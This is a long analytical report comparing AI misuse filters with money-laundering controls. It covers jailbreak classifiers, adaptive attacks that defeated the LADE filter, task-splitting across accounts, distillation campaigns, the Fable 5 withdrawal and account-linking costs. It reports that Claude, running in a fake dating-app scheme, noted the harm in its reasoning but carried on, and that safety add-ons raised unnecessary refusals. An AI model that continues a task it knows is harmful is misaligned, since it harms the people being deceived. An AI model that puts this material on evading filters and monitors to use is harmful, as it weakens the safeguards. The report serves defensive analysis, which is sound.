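OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who cite the company's safety reports on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. A fast classifier first checks only whether the content is related to biology. If it is, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it. Recognising a topic is simpler than recognising bad intent, and to avoid the second check an attacker has to hide the subject as well as the purpose. However, the system also has to run the second check on ordinary biology homework. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of a jailbreak instead.

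A newer probe from the AI company Reflection AI keeps a running memory of the conversation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes training it on more than a million individually labelled pieces of conversations. The probe thereby learns to flag a harmful request and then lower its score if the model refuses, so that the refusal can reach the user. It caught 93.1% of harmful pieces, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model that read the text.

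The researchers set both detectors to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. That limit is a hundred times Anthropic's refusal rate, but the two figures aren't comparable because the validation conversations were deliberately more difficult than most real traffic.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that the security company Gray Swan had carried out on Reflection AI's model. With the probe in place, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. This drop probably overstates the protection. The attackers could not adapt to the probe in the replay, and the researchers counted an attack as blocked even if the probe flagged it only at the end of the reply, when the user might already have most of the answer.

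### How much expert time an attack takes

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests the safeguards of several companies, so its results don't depend on developers' accounts of their own products. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers systems released up to October 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first system, using a weakness that was already public. The same task took more than seven hours on the second system and required a new method.

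This is a roughly 40-fold increase, but it comes from only two systems, and biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas. The same model could be much easier to attack on other subjects. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and some recent systems still failed against simple, widely known methods. People who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards cheaply, and the developer can't repair their copies.

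More capable models weren't reliably safer. When the institute compared models' GPQA scores with their resistance to attack, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The effort a company put into its safeguards mattered more.

An expert needs seven hours to find a jailbreak, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer. But anyone who gets a working jailbreak from an expert can skip the search, at least until the company blocks it.

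### When attackers adapt to the filter

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found that attacks that adapted to a model's refusals succeeded on about 5 to 9% of harmful requests to recent Claude models, while fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. None of the tests in this section isolates the effect of learning whether a request was blocked or allowed, so they don't show whether that feedback alone is enough to defeat a deployed filter.

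In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked their own filter, LADE, although developers rarely have much reason to publish a filter's failures. Before a model writes its reply, LADE takes the probabilities the model assigns to each possible first token and compares them with those for known harmful requests. It blocks the new request if they are similar enough.

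The LADE filter flagged all 50 harmful prompts in a standard attack that didn't take the filter into account. When the researchers gave the attacker complete knowledge of LADE, including its threshold, LADE flagged only 24. Four other filters did worse against attacks designed for them. The best flagged 11 prompts, and each of the others flagged one or none.

Lee and colleagues think LADE did better because it depends on the same model that has to produce the harmful answer. The attacker must change the model's first-token probabilities without losing that answer. A separate filter is easier to fool because the attacker can work more independently on getting the answer and getting it past the filter. Anthropic similarly argues that its probes are harder to fool than a model's final output.

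This test was much harsher than any a chatbot user could carry out, because the attacker knew every setting of each filter and could try thousands of versions of each prompt. The results also cover only whether the filter flagged a prompt, and a model may still refuse a request that its filter missed. But a filter that scored 100% against a standard attack missed more than half the prompts once the attacker adapted to it, so a high score on a fixed test is weak evidence of how long a filter will keep working.

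### When the model changes

A filter can also stop working without an attack. One form of drift occurs when a company updates a model, because the update changes the internal numbers that probes and similar classifiers depend on.

In March 2026, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues studied the problem in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, using classifiers that detect abusive online comments. Each classifier used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts inside a model. The researchers trained the classifiers on the original embeddings, then shifted the embeddings to imitate a model update. Before the shift, the classifiers scored a randomly chosen abusive comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 85% of the time. After a small shift, this fell to 50%, no better than chance.

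The classifiers' average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and they were more than 80% confident in 72% of their mistakes. A company that monitored only average confidence could therefore miss the failure.

However, the researchers only simulated an update, mostly on small models, and acknowledge that a real one may behave differently. The shift may also have been much larger than the roughly 1 degree they report. Their formula for random noise adds a separate error to each number in the embedding, which has at least 896 of them. If they applied the formula as written, the errors would together turn the embedding by about 31 degrees. A classifier's failure after a change that large would be less surprising.

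Another experiment suggests that some of what a model has learned internally survives a real change to the model. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small add-ons that make a model follow a constitution more closely, an alternative to blocking its replies. They trained the add-ons on unfinished versions of several models, then attached them unchanged to the finished versions, where they still made the models harder to jailbreak. On one model, the best add-ons raised the defence's success rate against adaptive attacks over several messages by about 30 percentage points, but they also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 10 to 18 points on tests designed to provoke unnecessary refusals.

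This makes a total failure after every update seem less likely than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. It doesn't show that a probe would still work after an update, because an add-on that steers a model isn't a classifier. Companies can check by testing the classifier on labelled examples each time they change the model, and retraining a linear probe takes little compute.

### Rapid response to new jailbreaks

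A company can also repair a filter after someone gets past it. In one method, called rapid response, the company finds a new jailbreak, adds examples of it to the training data and retrains the classifier. Anthropic suggests looking for new jailbreaks among users who repeatedly set off the classifiers. That search can miss an attacker whose first attempt works.

Lee and colleagues tested a simple form of rapid response. LADE initially flagged 42% of the prompts from one kind of automated jailbreak. The researchers then added some of the prompts it had missed to LADE's list of known harmful requests, which required no retraining. After that, LADE flagged 93.5% of other prompts from the same attack.

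The share of harmless requests that LADE flagged also rose, from 2.2% to 5.4%. If each new kind of jailbreak added 3.2 points, LADE would flag about 18% of harmless requests after five new kinds. To prevent this, a company would have to retrain the filter more carefully or remove old examples, but removing them could make old attacks work again, as in Dalvi and colleagues' game.

The 93.5% result comes from one round against one kind of attack. The researchers did not let the attacker respond to the updated filter. Lowet and Kurzeja first trained their add-ons on examples of successful jailbreaks, but these add-ons worked poorly against jailbreaks that weren't among those examples.

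How much rapid response helps also depends on how hard the next jailbreak is to find. Suppose an attacker needs F hours to find one, and the company needs P hours to notice and block it, after which the attacker starts again. The attacker then has a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

P / (F + P).

| Time to find a jailbreak | Share of time with a working jailbreak if the company takes 48 hours | If it takes 6 hours |
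|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99.7% | 97% |
| 7 hours | 87% | 46% |
| 100 hours | 32% | 6% |

The first two times are roughly what the AI Security Institute measured. The third is how long a red-teamer took to find the only universal jailbreak reported for Anthropic's exchange classifier. The response times are invented. When a jailbreak takes 10 minutes to find, even a very fast response does almost nothing to reduce the risk, but when it takes 100 hours, responding in 6 hours instead of 48 removes most of the remaining risk.

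Attackers can shorten the search by sharing it. If ten people search independently and tell one another what they find, a search that would take one person 100 hours takes about 10 on average. If the response takes 6 hours, they would have a working jailbreak 38% of the time instead of 6%.

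## AI misuse filters in use

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and withdrew it three days later on government orders, after Amazon researchers got past one of its filters.

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted organisations that defend computer networks. Fable 5 was the version for everyone else, so the case for releasing it rested largely on its filters. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). In biology, it took the cruder approach of blocking almost every question (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

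### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. According to unnamed sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called US officials on the evening of June 11 about a report in which its researchers described bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. Amazon said it does not share details of such discussions.

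The next afternoon, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and didn't explain the threat. That evening the White House put the models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask. A source familiar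 with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had been overconfident and should have fixed the problem or paused access. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* added that Anthropic had judged the model too risky to release without safeguards, so an easy way past them could be a national security problem.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence that what Amazon obtained was not dangerous, but weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could have obtained with the same technique. Anthropic maintains that the technique unlocked nothing unique to the model, and reports that government testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

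Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

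Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, and Anthropic presumably spent some of that time in talks with the government. If the model had stayed online and Anthropic had taken 19 days to block each new jailbreak, an attacker who needed 100 hours to find each one would have had a working jailbreak 82% of the time. The 99% figure also covers only the technique that Amazon reported, and an attacker can try variations if that technique is blocked.

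### What the classifiers block

After the return, Anthropic published a list of what it wants Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block. Many entries are dual-use, meaning attackers and defenders both need them.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-ins to test security, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can better identify trusted users |
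| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

An authorised security test and a criminal break-in can involve identical requests. A classifier that sees only text can't verify what distinguishes them, which is who is asking and with whose permission.

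Anthropic blocks many low-risk requests as a "safety margin", which means setting the threshold ε low. Suppose dangerous requests score 0.9, the threshold is 0.3, and a jailbreak lowers any score by 0.2. A fairly harmless request that scored 0.4 now scores 0.2 and gets through, but a dangerous one still scores 0.7 and is blocked. Anthropic thinks every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June let through only fairly harmless requests. If so, the margin worked as intended in Amazon's test, but the government still ordered the restrictions.

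Filters that leave a margin for safety also catch some honest users' requests. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests rerouted from Fable 5 to a less capable model by about 85%. Questions about lab results or symptoms now usually get through, while dual-use questions, including those on virology and toxicology, still go to the weaker model. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but the 85% figure alone doesn't show whether more harmful requests now get through.

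Fable 5 notifies users when it switches their request to another model, which also gives feedback to anyone probing the filter. Anthropic had planned to hide these switches only when users asked for help developing advanced AI models, but it reversed the decision after users objected, according to the Center for AI Safety. Hidden switches would have misled people probing the filter, just as a bank misleads a launderer when it files a suspicious activity report (SAR) but leaves the account open. Honest users would also have received worse answers without knowing why.

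### A draft scale for jailbreaks

The dispute over Amazon's report was partly about severity, for which the industry had no agreed measure. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four points:

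- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have,
- how many different attack tasks it works on,
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack, and
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 whatever its other scores.

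Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have been severe. Today it would rate 0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Amazon's jailbreak would also rate at or near 0, according to Anthropic's account of its tests.

Rating jailbreaks against existing tools makes sense for deciding which to fix first. But a jailbreak's rating then falls whenever another company releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards, even though the release helps attackers. A government worried about the total danger might not accept the lower rating as a reason to do nothing, and it might also hesitate to let a developer rate jailbreaks of its own product.

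### Misuse that looks innocent one request at a time

The Amazon dispute was about a request that the filter arguably should have blocked. Some of the misuse Anthropic has documented consists of requests a filter would normally allow.

In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which a suspected state-sponsored group used Claude to carry out attacks largely autonomously. The group split the work into tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 this way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals.

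Evidence too weak to justify blocking one request can add up over many requests. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers send a certain kind of harmless-looking request twice as often as other people do. One such request raises the probability that an account is an attacker's from 0.01% to 0.02%. Ten raise it to about 9%, and 15 to about 77%. As with the car wash's deposits, this calculation overstates the probability for people whose ordinary work is repetitive, such as security consultants. And if an attacker sends the 15 requests from 15 accounts, the probability for each account rises only to 0.02%.

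Sometimes no request contains any sign of the harm. Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps in which Claude played people looking for a partner and sent about 2.4 million messages in two weeks. The apps had roughly three of these invented people for every real one and charged users to keep talking. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and neither the charges nor the deception was visible in any single exchange. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but carried on.

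The operators also used other companies' models for different jobs, such as making profile pictures. So each AI company saw only part of the scheme, as each bank does when launderers spread their money across several banks. Anthropic shared its findings with the other companies.

### Networks of fraudulent accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that networks of fraudulent accounts were collecting Claude's answers to train competing models. Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is a common and legitimate technique, but Anthropic forbids it without permission and doesn't offer Claude in China. OpenAI has drawn attention to similar campaigns since early 2025, and Google published an account of them in 2026.

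The September report describes several campaigns that Anthropic attributes to Chinese AI companies. It alleges that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, no more than an ordinary user might send. If the requests were spread evenly, a limit on each account's use would not have caught them. Alibaba's traffic was much heavier, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 each.

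Closing accounts did little to stop Alibaba. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. Unlike a launderer's bank accounts, these accounts were easy to replace, because the companies bought access from resellers who create accounts by the thousand with false identities and stolen payment cards. Attackers can also use an honest customer's account. In a separate case, criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

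An AI company that Anthropic doesn't name tried more than 12,000 requests on Claude, each with a different technique, to find out which would make it reveal its reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the company used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. It made more attempts against a real filter than Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer needed in the easiest setting, and its failures evidently didn't stop it. The filter protected a trade secret rather than dangerous knowledge, but someone could search for a gap in a misuse classifier in the same way.

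Filters did deter another company, Zhipu, at least from attacking one model. It tried to harvest Fable 5's cyber skills, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and a competitor's leading model. Anthropic observed that Zhipu's employees chose these models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. This displacement is better documented than most examples from banking, because Anthropic could see why the attackers switched as well as what they switched to.

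Attackers also use AI to evade other people's detectors. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild any detected malware until the products missed it. With this automation, each round of adaptation takes less work, so detectors that rely on fixed signatures become outdated sooner.

#### How much misuse the reports miss

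Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026. Strong filters could explain this, but so could the short time Fable 5 was on sale, which was only about two of those nine months.

Anthropic is also reporting on itself, and it chose the cases because they were notable, so we can't tell from them how common misuse is. No company can count misuse it doesn't notice, and an attacker who splits the work well enough across enough accounts looks like a set of ordinary customers. A blockchain keeps a record of a launderer's transfers, so investigators can trace them years later, but an AI company may have deleted the conversations by then.

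### Monitoring across requests and accounts

To find patterns like these, a company has to keep users' conversations long enough to compare them. Anthropic gives the example of attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. If each variation has a 1% chance of getting past a classifier that judges requests separately, 300 of them have a 95% chance of at least one success. Anyone who looks at all 300 together can recognize the attack.

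Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Some business customers objected. Regulated firms often want zero data retention, under which Anthropic's software analyses each prompt and reply and then discards both.

The compromise is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic announced it in September 2026, after working with more than 100 customers, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A public beta began in November, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026). In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable 5 with zero retention, so Anthropic had no stored conversations from them to compare.

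When Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards detects possible misuse, it alerts the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads the alert, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The customer's own staff then investigate (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*). OpenAI has previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, which would look for misuse spread over many requests without OpenAI reading the prompts.

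This arrangement is better suited to catching stolen keys than some other threats, because a customer can easily tell that a burst of activity at night didn't come from its own engineers. But a bank must hide a SAR from the customer it concerns, whereas this system sends its alerts to the customer, so a customer who is misusing Claude learns what the detector flagged. And if each customer sees only its own alerts, nobody may notice an attacker who spreads the work over several customers' accounts.

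### Traffic that the filters never saw

Monitoring also fails if traffic never reaches it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its Risk Report, a periodic assessment of its models' dangers, that its biological-weapons classifiers had not covered the platforms where contractors test and rate Claude's answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people held around 133 million exchanges on these platforms in that time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

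The cause was a setting intended for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that someone who wanted help with a weapon could probably have got a job at one of those vendors. Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the company's January 2026 classifiers, but no classifier would have blocked a contractor's questions about biological weapons that month.

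After Anthropic found the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse.

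This is reassuring about obvious misuse, and most of the conversations were too short to give anyone sustained help. But the search relied on one model to recognise harmful content, and it might have missed a contractor who split a project into innocent-looking questions.

A few contractors also exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, their access included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without its biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off their access within 90 minutes.

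Both failures resemble TD Bank's, where most transactions never went through automated monitoring. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have used a route the classifiers didn't cover. Anthropic concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", because the earlier report had left out the contractor platforms.

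Anthropic had little to gain commercially from publishing this, which makes it more credible than a company's praise for its own filters. According to The Next Web, no competitor has published anything comparable about its safeguards. Competitors may have had fewer failures, looked for them less carefully, or not disclosed them.

### The pause in new releases

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

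A filter can become inadequate even if it blocks as much as before. By Dalvi and colleagues' rule, attackers will put more time, money and accounts into getting past the same filter when a more capable model gives them more to gain. Finding a jailbreak may be worth 100 hours of work if it yields something available nowhere else, but may not be if a free model would provide the same thing.

The pause is costly for Anthropic, so it is fairly strong evidence that the company found a real weakness. Amodei didn't specify how good the classifiers have to become before releases resume, so that judgment is Anthropic's. Outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture may be able to check it, because the company has given them access to its models similar to what its employees have.

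## Which lessons carry over from laundering to AI filters

Several laundering methods have counterparts in AI misuse. Structuring resembles splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking requests, and chain-hopping resembles moving between AI companies. A mixer resembles a reseller that sends many people's requests through a shared pool of accounts. If these similarities are close, defences that work against launderers should also work against people who misuse AI.

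### Splitting a task

Banks respond to structuring by adding up deposits. By analogy, AI companies should judge requests together instead of one at a time. They have begun to do this, but it is harder because requests, unlike deposits, have no common unit to add up. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) explains that each answer may be acceptable by itself, and the harm appears only when someone combines them. A monitor has to work out how the answers could be used together, and the same combination often has harmless uses too.

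A launderer also has to get every dollar past a detector, while someone misusing AI can skip asking about anything they already know or can find in a textbook. The skipped questions may be the ones that would have revealed their purpose.

### Moving between AI companies

Chain-hopping makes tracers start again on each blockchain, which suggests that an attacker who switches AI companies will be hard to follow unless the companies compare records. But even two companies that pooled all their conversations might find no connection. Tracers can match the two sides of a swap because both ledgers are public and most of the value that goes in comes out again. AI companies' records are private, and the attacker carries knowledge from one company to the next, which has no amount to match. A payment card or network address used at both companies would be a better clue.

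Stolen cryptocurrency also has to reach an exchange or a broker before a thief can spend it as cash, so investigators can wait there. Most AI misuse has no such point, but biological misuse may have one. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) notes that an AI-generated biological design can do physical harm only once somebody synthesises it. Under 2024 US guidance, companies that make synthetic DNA should screen orders and verify customers. The paper warns against relying on this check alone, because someone could have the DNA made abroad.

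### Resold accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The reseller mixed requests from a company copying Claude's abilities with requests from unrelated customers. As with a cryptocurrency mixer, the other customers' activity makes the copying harder to detect, and blocking the whole pool also cuts off honest customers.

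Coins in a mixer all look alike, but a request sent through a reseller of AI access keeps its content. A classifier that reads single requests therefore works as well as before, even though the reseller hides who is asking. Account histories become less useful, because one account may now carry requests from many people.

Customers also have to trust the reseller, which can read their requests or secretly send them to a cheaper model. *KBF* (2026) audited 28 resold connections to AI models and found seven whose answers did not fit the advertised model. Someone using one of those seven to look for a jailbreak might be testing the wrong company's filter.

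### Differences that affect how long a filter lasts

| Feature | Money laundering | AI misuse | Who benefits in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | A suspicious activity report (SAR) is secret, and a freeze may come weeks later | A block usually appears within seconds | Attacker |
| Cost of a failed attempt | Frozen money, a lost account or prison | Usually a lost account at most | Attacker |
| Recall | Banks and token issuers can freeze money after it has moved | Nobody can take back an answer | Attacker |
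| Records | A blockchain is permanent | Companies often delete conversations within months | Attacker |
| Alternatives | Unregulated swap services, many of them on public ledgers | Open-weight models on the user's own computer | Attacker |
| Speed of change | The $10,000 threshold dates from 1972 | A company can retrain a filter in days | Defender |

Most of these differences favour the attacker. A filter on a company's model can only block access to abilities that freely downloadable models lack, because attackers can use those models instead. Launderers' alternatives are less complete, since investigators could still follow most of the Bybit money after it went through THORChain.

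A company cannot take back an answer it has given, and this matters most when one answer is enough to do harm. If a project takes 100 answers and the company closes the account after ten, the attacker keeps those ten but still lacks the other 90. A filter that catches only some requests can therefore protect better against long projects than against short ones.

Short-lived records make long projects harder to notice. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Google's cloud platform keeps them for 90 days, or 60 for certain highly capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that the company deletes business customers' conversations with its most capable models after 30 days, unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic has not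 explained why 30 days is the right number.

How long a company keeps its logs makes a large difference. In the earlier example, 15 harmless-looking requests raised the probability that an account was an attacker's to about 77%. If the requests come once a week, a 30-day log never holds more than five of them, enough to raise the probability to only 0.3%. A 90-day log can hold 13, enough to raise it to about 45%. A company could narrow this gap by keeping a running score for each account after deleting the text.

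The defender's main advantage is being able to change quickly, but the table overstates it. Banks can change their private monitoring rules much faster than Congress or the Treasury can change a public threshold. And an AI company can respond quickly only to jailbreaks it has noticed.

Feedback and the consequences of failure together determine how many attempts an attacker can make. An AI company can't easily hide a block from attackers without also hiding it from honest users, but it has more control over the consequences of a failed attempt.

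### What 1,000 flagged requests would cost

Suppose an attacker will find a jailbreak after 1,000 flagged requests, and the company closes an account after 20. The attacker needs 50 accounts.

Opening accounts can be very cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports a year of prices for the text-message codes that many websites require from new users. Sellers charged an average of $0.26 per code for the United States, $0.10 for the United Kingdom and $4.93 for Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face stricter identity rules. At the American price, codes for 50 accounts cost $13. The real cost would be higher because some codes fail and an AI company may also ask for a payment card, but even a tenfold increase would deter few people.

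The company can raise the number of accounts by linking them. If it recognises groups of accounts that belong together, it can count their flags jointly and close the whole group at 20. Let N be the flagged requests the attacker needs, L the limit and g the number of accounts in each group. Then

accounts needed = N × g / L.

The company can also raise the price of each account by verifying identity. The table's $100 figure for a verified account is invented.

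| How the company counts flags | Accounts needed | Cost at $0.26 per account | Cost at $100 per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| For each account separately | 50 | $13 | $5,000 |
| For groups of 10 | 500 | $130 | $50,000 |
| For groups of 50 | 2,500 | $650 | $250,000 |

Linking accounts hinders an attacker little while accounts are cheap, and identity checks hinder a well-funded attacker little if each account has its own limit on flags. When the two measures are combined, their effects multiply. If the company could link all of an attacker's accounts, however many there were, the attacker's search would end after 20 flags.

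These numbers fit what Anthropic has seen. The AI company that tried more than 12,000 techniques on Claude would have needed 600 accounts if each attempt had counted as a flag. At the American price, codes for those accounts would have cost $156.

Identity checks can also make failure dangerous for attackers, which puts them in a position closer to a launderer's. If each closed account has a 2% chance of leading police to the attacker, someone who loses 50 accounts has a 36% chance of escaping.

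The company could instead lower the limit, but honest users also set off filters. Someone who sends 100 requests a day to a filter that wrongly flags 0.05% of them will collect 20 flags in about 400 days. With a limit of five flags, they would lose their account after about 100 days, unless old flags expired. Chemists and security researchers would lose theirs sooner, because their questions look more suspicious than most.

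### Monitoring across accounts

Linking accounts works best when their owner has been careless. Anthropic connected the accounts it attributes to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek through shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation.

A company can also look for similar or complementary requests without knowing who owns the accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tested a monitor that does this as requests arrive. The monitor caught misuse spread over several accounts 30% earlier in an attack than standard monitors, and added almost no delay to about 99% of traffic. It also helped against jailbreaks during two months of red-teaming, because attackers reused variants of them on different accounts.

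Unrelated people can look like one attacker. For example, thirty students with the same chemistry assignment may send similar questions on the same evening. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* treats this as a basic limit, since a group of similar accounts could belong to people who share their answers or to people who have never met. A related problem arises in banking, where some law enforcement agencies told GAO that currency transaction reports are of no use to them when the reports combine the cash of many unrelated people.

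The other objection is privacy, because a company can compare only what it has kept. Anthropic says its staff can't read the conversations it keeps from these business customers by default. A small group of reviewers may look when an automated system flags something, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. This limits casual snooping, but the conversations still exist for 30 days, and in that time a hacker could steal them or a court could order the company to hand them over. Letting customers store the conversations themselves reduces that risk, but they then have to pay for the storage and for staff to review the alerts.

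### Checking who the customer is

Early proposals to bring banks' "know your customer" identity checks into AI focused on people who train models. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government ensure that companies renting out large amounts of computing power check their clients. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies verify foreign customers, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024).

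Feldman and colleagues apply the idea to people who use biological AI tools. They argue that software can't reliably judge whether a new protein is dangerous, so the company that runs the tool should also ask who wants it. In their scheme, a university or other research institution vouches for each researcher. The company then screens what the tool produces and watches for behaviour that doesn't fit the researcher's stated purpose. Someone developing an influenza vaccine could generate virus-like proteins and continue after a review. The same proteins would prompt a more serious inquiry if the user had said they were studying mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy.

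Checking who customers are partly solves the problem that attackers and defenders can send identical requests. It could also help honest users, because a company that knows its customers can unblock work it now refuses to everyone. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) likewise recommends access tiers based on risk. It suggests that funders offer cheap or free computing to developers who control access properly, which would address the objection that checks cost money and bring in no revenue.

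AI companies have already adopted some checks. Anthropic asks some users for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. OpenAI gives security researchers access to restricted abilities after an identity check, and since September 2026 they have also needed a login key stored on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A thief who steals only the password can't use the account. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access*, which covers a similar programme for businesses and security professionals, that it does not expect such measures to prevent all misuse.

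#### The case against

The digital-rights group EFF (2026) told a Senate committee that proving one's age online is far more invasive than showing an ID to a bouncer. It also objects to age checks for chatbots because hackers have repeatedly broken into the companies that hold the documents, and because every conversation could be linked to a verified person. Anthropic has an outside company, Persona, store the images, so a thief would have to break into Persona rather than Anthropic. Fight for the Future (2026), which campaigns against online surveillance, warns that universal checks would encourage people to censor themselves. Reason Foundation's *Missouri House Bill 2032 could restrict anonymous speech online* (2026) objects to a state bill that would freeze the account of any chatbot user who doesn't submit to an ID-based check.

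These groups mostly opposed child-safety laws that would apply to every user. Their objections are weaker against an identity check only for people who want help breaking into computer networks, because everyone else could stay anonymous. But if companies extend the checks to more subjects as models improve, someone with an embarrassing medical question may eventually have to show a passport too.

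Identity checks also fail against some of the people they are meant to stop. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* found a seller offering TikTok accounts that had apparently already passed China's real-name check, so verified accounts can be bought too. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that a government could set up a fake research institution, that an employee of a real one could misuse the tool slowly, and that the scheme would not cover open-weight models. They still call bank-style checks a "proven model", which is generous given how little laundering banks seem to stop and how easily TD Bank's corrupt employees got around its checks.

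### Sharing information between companies

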